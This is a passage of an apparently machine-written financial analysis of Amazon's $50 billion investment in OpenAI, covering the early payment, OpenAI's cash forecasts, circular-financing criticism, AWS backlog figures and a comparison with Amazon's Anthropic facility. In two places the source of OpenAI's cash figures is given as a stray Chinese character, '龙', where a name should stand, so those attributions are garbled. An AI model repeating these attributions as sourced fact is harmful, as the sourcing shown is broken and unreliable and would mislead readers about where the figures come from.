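OpenAI can also use the money for deposits and construction. On 22 July, days before Amazon's last payment, OpenAI announced its first data centre as lead developer, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026). Shopifreaks' *OpenAI raises its projected compute spending to $750B through 2030* (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed $20 billion to the site, in Effingham County, Georgia, and arranged for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity between 2028 and 2032. By Parekh's estimate, 3.2 gigawatts of capacity would cost at least $160 billion, so the $20 billion probably leaves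 out the chips or covers only part of the site. A company that develops a data centre has to find more of the money itself, long before the computers run, than one that rents. Early cash is useful for such a project, though nothing public connects Amazon's payment to this one.

The extra $35 billion can also make borrowing easier, because lenders will worry less about a company with more cash. OpenAI plans to fund some of its growth with debt, but loans are expensive for it because it has no credit rating from the major agencies, Dina reported.

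The payment may also have replaced some borrowing. Suppose OpenAI would otherwise have borrowed $35 billion from the end of July 2026 until a payment from Amazon in mid-June 2027, ahead of a listing. At a hypothetical interest rate of 10 per cent, the loan would have cost about $3.1 billion. Amazon can borrow at around 4 per cent, so providing the money over the same period cost it about $1.2 billion. If the difference was close to this large, paying early was a cheap way for Amazon to help OpenAI, and OpenAI could have offered something in return that left both companies better off, though there is no evidence that it did.

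The money delayed OpenAI's next fundraising only briefly. By September OpenAI was approaching private investors again, and it has since given them more time to decide. With less cash, it might have had to accept a lower price to finish sooner.

### When the other investors paid

SoftBank and Nvidia each committed $30 billion in the same round. Nvidia had earlier signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion, but this became a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

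OpenAI's cash balance limits how much the two companies can have paid by the end of March. 龙 put its cash and securities at $40 billion at the end of December and just over $73 billion three months later, an increase of $33 billion. OpenAI also burned $3.7 billion in that time, so it must have received about $37 billion from outside, mainly from the funding round. Amazon provided $15 billion of this on the last day of the quarter, which leaves about $22 billion from everyone else:

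- Committed by all investors except Amazon: $122 billion − $50 billion = $72 billion
- Received from them by 31 March: about $22 billion
- Still to come: about $50 billion

SoftBank and Nvidia had promised $60 billion between them, so they cannot have paid much more than a third of it by then. If the smaller investors had already paid their $12 billion, SoftBank and Nvidia had paid only about $10 billion. These figures are rough because OpenAI may also have borrowed or repaid money during the quarter.

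Amazon was not unusual in paying in stages. By the end of March, it had paid 30 per cent of its commitment, and the other investors together had paid about the same share of theirs. Amazon had paid the rest by the end of July. The cash balance does not show when SoftBank and Nvidia had to pay the rest of their commitments, or on what conditions, so it is not clear whether Amazon finished before them.

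### Would OpenAI have run short without the money?

OpenAI did not need the $35 billion to get through 2026. It began April with $73 billion, and on the latest forecast it would burn about $41 billion of that by the end of December. That would leave about $32 billion without any more money from investors. In June, just after OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, 龙 judged that the company did not need to raise more money soon at the rate it was then spending.

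Money from the rest of the round makes OpenAI's position stronger still. If the other investors pay their remaining $50 billion by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's forecasts are right, its cash would be roughly:

| | Without Amazon's $35 billion | With Amazon's $35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | $82 billion | $117 billion |
| End of 2027 | $42 billion | $77 billion |

These totals exclude new borrowing and the private fundraising that began in September. On these forecasts, OpenAI could pay its bills through 2027 without Amazon's second tranche.

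The payment looks more important if revenue falls short of the forecast. Revenue of $63 billion in 2027 would be 80 per cent more than in 2026 but 40 per cent below the forecast. If commitments to suppliers then prevented OpenAI from cutting its spending, it would burn $82 billion that year. It would end the year with $35 billion in cash, or with nothing if Amazon had not paid. Few companies would let their cash fall that far, so OpenAI would have had to start cutting costs or raising money many months earlier.

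The early payment arguably made little difference in the long run. The $35 billion is about a twentieth of OpenAI's forecast spending on computing through 2030, and Amazon had already promised it. If OpenAI lists its shares in the first half of 2027, as it now plans, Amazon would have had to pay by then anyway, so paying early would have given OpenAI the same money, for the same number of shares, less than a year sooner.

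But Amazon's promise was conditional, and OpenAI was least likely to meet the conditions when it most needed the cash. The delay to OpenAI's listing showed that this risk was real, and Amazon removed it by paying early. According to Dina, two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved quickly. OpenAI can now wait for a better price without risking the $35 billion.

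## Whether Amazon's money comes back to Amazon

Some of Amazon's $50 billion will almost certainly return to Amazon as payment for cloud services. OpenAI has promised to spend $138 billion with AWS, and it pays its suppliers from the same pool of cash that holds its investors' money. Critics call this *circular financing*, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. They worry that part of the demand AWS reports is paid for with Amazon's own cash.

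Amazon's investment could pay for at most 36 per cent of the AWS contracts. OpenAI has to find the other $88 billion elsewhere, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether it can.

### What the critics say

*Experts say Amazon is playing the long game* (Roytburg, 2025) contains the bluntest criticism, made while Amazon and OpenAI were still discussing an investment of at least $10 billion. Charles Fitzgerald, a cloud infrastructure investor who used to work at Microsoft, said OpenAI did not have the cash to honour the $38 billion contract it had just signed with AWS. He called the contract "a fake deal" or, more politely, a framework, and thought OpenAI would spend much less. He said the arrangement "certainly looks like circular financing" and that an investment from Amazon would help to hide the gap.

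heise online's *Fresh money for OpenAI*, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI was supposed to spend the money from those earlier talks on AWS capacity. No such restriction appears in the public terms of the final deal.

The economist Dean Baker (2026) makes a broader argument about Amazon, Google and Anthropic in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*. He sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising start-up that is also its customer. But he points out that the investor's money pays some of the customer's bills directly and also reassures other investors, who then put in money of their own. The same could be true of OpenAI, since Amazon's promise made up 41 per cent of the $122 billion round.

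Commentary on the completed payment was milder. In August, Lee (2026) described it in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* as a strategic move to trade capital for "AI compute demand and cloud growth". This is close to what the critics allege, but Lee presented it as a sensible reason to invest.

### One dollar through the accounts

Suppose OpenAI spends one dollar of Amazon's investment on AWS:

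1. Amazon buys $1 of OpenAI shares. Its cash falls by $1 and its investments rise by $1. It records no expense.
2. OpenAI's cash rises by $1, and so does its shareholders' equity. It records no revenue, because selling shares is not a sale to a customer.
3. OpenAI rents $1 of computing power from AWS. Its cash falls by $1 and it records a $1 cost.
4. AWS records $1 of revenue, and Amazon's cash rises by $1.

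Amazon now has its dollar back, though it has had to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity. AWS made $17.8 billion of operating income on $46.0 billion of sales in the third quarter, an average of about 39 cents per dollar. Amazon also still owns the shares, so OpenAI has in effect exchanged part of the company for computing power.

The dollar also improves Amazon's free cash flow, which ignores the share purchase but counts the cloud payment.

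None of this is improper if the shares were worth what Amazon paid. Under US accounting rules, a supplier that pays a customer must generally deduct the payment from its revenue unless it gets something of equal value in return. Amazon has a good case that the shares were worth the price, because SoftBank and many asset managers paid the same price in the same round.

If the OpenAI shares later collapsed, Amazon would record the loss outside its operating income, and AWS's past revenue would stay as reported. An investor who looked only at AWS's results would therefore not see the loss.

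### How much of the bill could Amazon's money pay?

The usual comparison is between Amazon's whole investment and the whole of OpenAI's AWS contracts:

$50 billion ÷ $138 billion = 36 per cent

This understates how much Amazon's money could matter in the first few years. Amazon paid the $50 billion in four months, while the contracts run for seven and eight years. At the contracts' average rate of $17.9 billion a year, Amazon's money could cover all of OpenAI's AWS bills for 2.8 years.

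But OpenAI mixes Amazon's money with its other funds. It began 2026 with about $40 billion, expected $35 billion of revenue during the year, and had commitments of $122 billion from the funding round. If all of that arrived in 2026, Amazon's $50 billion would be about a quarter of the $197 billion total. On that basis, about a quarter of what OpenAI pays AWS would be Amazon's money. That is about $4.5 billion a year at the average rate, or 2.4 per cent of AWS's annualised sales of $184 billion.

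The 2.4 per cent figure leaves out Anthropic and Baker's indirect effect, which nobody can measure. Even so, Amazon's investment in OpenAI cannot explain much of AWS's current revenue.

### The case for funding a customer

Amazon's defenders can accept that the money comes back to Amazon. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Roytburg that there was "a lot of circular economics happening right now" because revenue alone could not yet pay for training the best models. Sag agreed that investing in customers increases the risk. But the investment also gives Amazon a customer for its new data centres, which might otherwise stand empty.

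Suppliers have long financed their customers. General Motors set up a lending business in 1919 so that people could buy its cars on credit. But when Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, lent heavily to young telecoms companies in the late 1990s, many of them could not repay after the market crashed. The two cases differ in whether the customers had enough income of their own, and OpenAI has much more than Lucent's weakest borrowers did. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its average quarterly bill from AWS, but it also has many other bills and still loses money.

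Jassy has defended the spending by arguing that Amazon commits much of it late. According to VectorShift's transcript of the July earnings call, he said Amazon starts paying for a data centre about two years before it can install servers. It buys the servers only a few months before they go into use, and will not buy them if the demand has gone. He said the servers earn back their cost in a little under three years, and most new AI contracts last at least five.

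Other customers also want the capacity. In October, Jassy said AWS had sold all its large blocks of capacity for 2026, that 2027 was "largely sold out", and that a good part of 2028 was also sold, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). If OpenAI alone had dropped out that month, AWS could probably have rented most of its Nvidia capacity to someone else. Trainium capacity would be harder to rent out again because a new customer may have to adapt its software first.

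### Could OpenAI pay without its suppliers?

On its own forecasts, OpenAI could get through 2027 without Amazon's last $35 billion. That is too easy a test of the critics' argument, because it leaves in the first $15 billion from Amazon and the $30 billion from Nvidia, which also sells to OpenAI. Taking out both companies' money gives a very different result:

| OpenAI's cash | With the whole funding round | Without Amazon and Nvidia |
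|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | $117 billion | $37 billion |
| End of 2027 | $77 billion | −$3 billion |

These figures assume the other investors pay in full, and they exclude new borrowing and later fundraising. OpenAI would also have had fewer shares outstanding, so it could have sold the $80 billion of stock to someone else, but its slow autumn fundraising suggests this would have been difficult at the same price.

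Fitzgerald was therefore right that OpenAI needs its suppliers' money to keep spending at the planned rate. But "fake" goes too far, because OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly since he said it, and without that money OpenAI would probably still have bought computing power, though less of it.

### Would OpenAI have chosen AWS anyway?

OpenAI signed its first contract with AWS before Amazon owned any of its shares, when it was buying computing power from almost every available supplier. Oracle has about $300 billion of contracts with OpenAI, more than twice as much as AWS, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). No known investment by Oracle in OpenAI's shares explains the size of those contracts.

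The $100 billion expansion gives the critics a stronger case. OpenAI signed it on the same day as the investment and agreed to use Trainium chips, which it had not previously promised to use on a large scale. OpenAI would probably have rented more from AWS anyway, but Amazon's money very likely had some influence on the choice of chip.

Amazon lost that influence over future spending when it finished paying. OpenAI's new AWS agreement in October came without a new investment, which is some evidence that OpenAI wants AWS's services for their own sake.

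### What AWS's backlog shows

AWS's backlog is the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but that AWS has not yet earned. Amazon reports it for contracts with original terms of more than a year. It has never published OpenAI's share, but the announced contracts allow a rough estimate:

| Date | Backlog | The full $138 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $364 billion | 38 per cent |
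| 30 June 2026 | $496 billion | 28 per cent |
| 30 September 2026 | $578 billion | 24 per cent |

The March figure comes from Amazon's quarterly report, the June figure from Chen's *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (2026), and the September figure from EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026). These two contracts' true shares should be lower, because OpenAI has already used some of the capacity it promised to buy. The new agreement could raise the September share.

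The fall in OpenAI's share of the backlog from 38 to 24 per cent is less reassuring once Anthropic is included, because Amazon invests in both laboratories. In April Anthropic signed a contract to spend at least $110 billion with AWS, which could explain about five sixths of the $132 billion rise in the backlog in the following quarter. Together the two laboratories account for up to $248 billion of the September backlog, or 43 per cent.

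If the new OpenAI agreement is small, that still leaves at least $330 billion from other customers. The whole backlog was only about $200 billion in June 2025, so these customers have also signed a lot of new business.

A customer's commitment in the backlog is also weaker evidence of demand than a paid bill. Amazon warns that the timing of the revenue depends on how much customers use its services and whether AWS meets its obligations. Amazon's contract with OpenAI includes obligations about the performance of AWS's chips, so if Trainium4 performs worse than expected, that could affect how much OpenAI has to pay. AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's computing contracts.

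AWS depends less on the laboratories for its current sales than for its backlog. In July Jassy put all of AWS's AI revenue at a little over $25 billion a year, about 15 per cent of its total. That figure may exclude some of the laboratories' spending on ordinary processors. AWS's sales grew by 39 per cent in the third quarter. If OpenAI was paying the average rate under its 2025 contract, about $1.4 billion a quarter, growth without those payments would have been 35 per cent.

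In December 2025, Fitzgerald proposed waiting two years and then checking how much of the headline figure had become AWS revenue. The result should start to show in 2027, when OpenAI begins to use Trainium on a large scale. Outsiders may need OpenAI's listing documents to see it.

### Amazon's $20 billion facility for Anthropic

Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic ties money to computing much more tightly. Anthropic can draw when it wants on the $20 billion that Amazon promised in April 2026, and more of that sum becomes available each time AWS reaches a milestone in delivering capacity. In return, Anthropic can issue Amazon convertible notes or, once it is listed, common stock.

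| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | $50 billion, all paid | $13 billion paid by the end of April, plus up to $20 billion |
| AWS contracts | $138 billion over seven and eight years | At least $110 billion over ten years |
| Investment as a share of contracts | 36 per cent | Up to 30 per cent |
| When the cash is available | In full by July 2026 | As AWS delivers capacity |
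| If the customer uses less | Not disclosed | Anthropic pays the difference |

The terms of Anthropic's contract with Amazon come from Anthropic's listing documents, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic can end the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) adds that Amazon cannot own more than 12 per cent of Anthropic, and that the public copy of the financing agreement redacts how much money each amount of capacity releases.

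The facility is closer to circular financing than the OpenAI investment is, because the cash becomes available at about the time the cloud bills arrive. It is also safer for Amazon, because Amazon does not have to provide the money until it has capacity to rent out.

The disclosed OpenAI terms contain no such schedule, and if the undisclosed conditions included one, Amazon could have waived it. Once OpenAI had the money, it was free to spend it with Oracle or Microsoft. Amazon's payment was therefore less circular and riskier than its Anthropic facility.

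### Who loses if demand falls?

If OpenAI failed, Amazon's OpenAI shares would fall in value and AWS would lose a large customer at the same time. It would take a long time for the cloud contracts to earn enough profit to cover the loss on the shares. At AWS's average operating margin of 39 per cent, the full $138 billion of contracts would produce about $53 billion of operating profit, only slightly more than the $50 billion Amazon invested. If OpenAI paid $17.9 billion a year for two years and then collapsed, Amazon would have earned about $14 billion of operating profit and lost up to $50 billion on the shares.

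Baker warns in the subtitle that "paying customers to buy your stuff is not profitable". That is about right here if Amazon's OpenAI shares become worthless. If they keep their value, Amazon has both the shares and the profit on the cloud contracts. The investment makes sense as a bet on OpenAI, but it would be a very expensive way to buy sales.

The argument that AWS could rent the capacity to someone else is strongest if only OpenAI gets into trouble. A general fall in demand for AI would also hurt the other likely customers. Amazon could stop ordering servers, as Jassy says, but it would still have the buildings. At the end of March it also had $106 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun, including some for warehouses and offices.

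AI developers would be in a similar position. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has fixed cloud bills while its customers can leave at any time. OpenAI also depends heavily on subscribers who can cancel.

### What regulators and investors have said

Competition regulators have worried more about control than about inflated revenue. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the AI developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and for competitors to get computing power and skilled staff. Britain's competition authority reviewed Amazon's partnership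 with Anthropic in 2024 and decided it did not qualify for a merger investigation. Both reviews came before Amazon invested in OpenAI, and neither regulator is known to have challenged that investment.

OpenAI can buy from many cloud providers, which partly addresses the American concern. Amazon has also invested in two competing laboratories, which raises a new concern, though its small stake in OpenAI gives it little control over the company.

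Accounting is another difficulty. Baker calculates that gains on Anthropic shares made up roughly half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026. The value of such holdings can be uncertain even when both companies publish accounts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for Amazon's OpenAI shares.

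Investors were worried about companies' reliance on OpenAI well before the autumn. In January Microsoft's shares fell 10 per cent in a day after it reported a backlog of about $620 billion, nearly half of it from OpenAI. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group, said in Axios' *Amazon bets on OpenAI even as Wall Street cools* (2026) that OpenAI had been a halo for its partners and would become "the noose around their neck".

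Amazon's shares fell more than 7 per cent in after-hours trading on 29 October, even though AWS had just reported its fastest growth in nearly five years (Bishop, 2026, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*). Amazon's profit had missed forecasts. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, attributed the fall to Amazon's AI spending. Neither explanation is specific to OpenAI.

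AWS was still selling computing capacity as fast as it could install it that autumn, so the wider fall in AI shares did not show that demand had dropped. But the fall made the critics' question about OpenAI's other sources of money more pressing, because when outside investors become cautious, OpenAI has to rely more on its own revenue, on lenders, or on the companies that sell it computing power.
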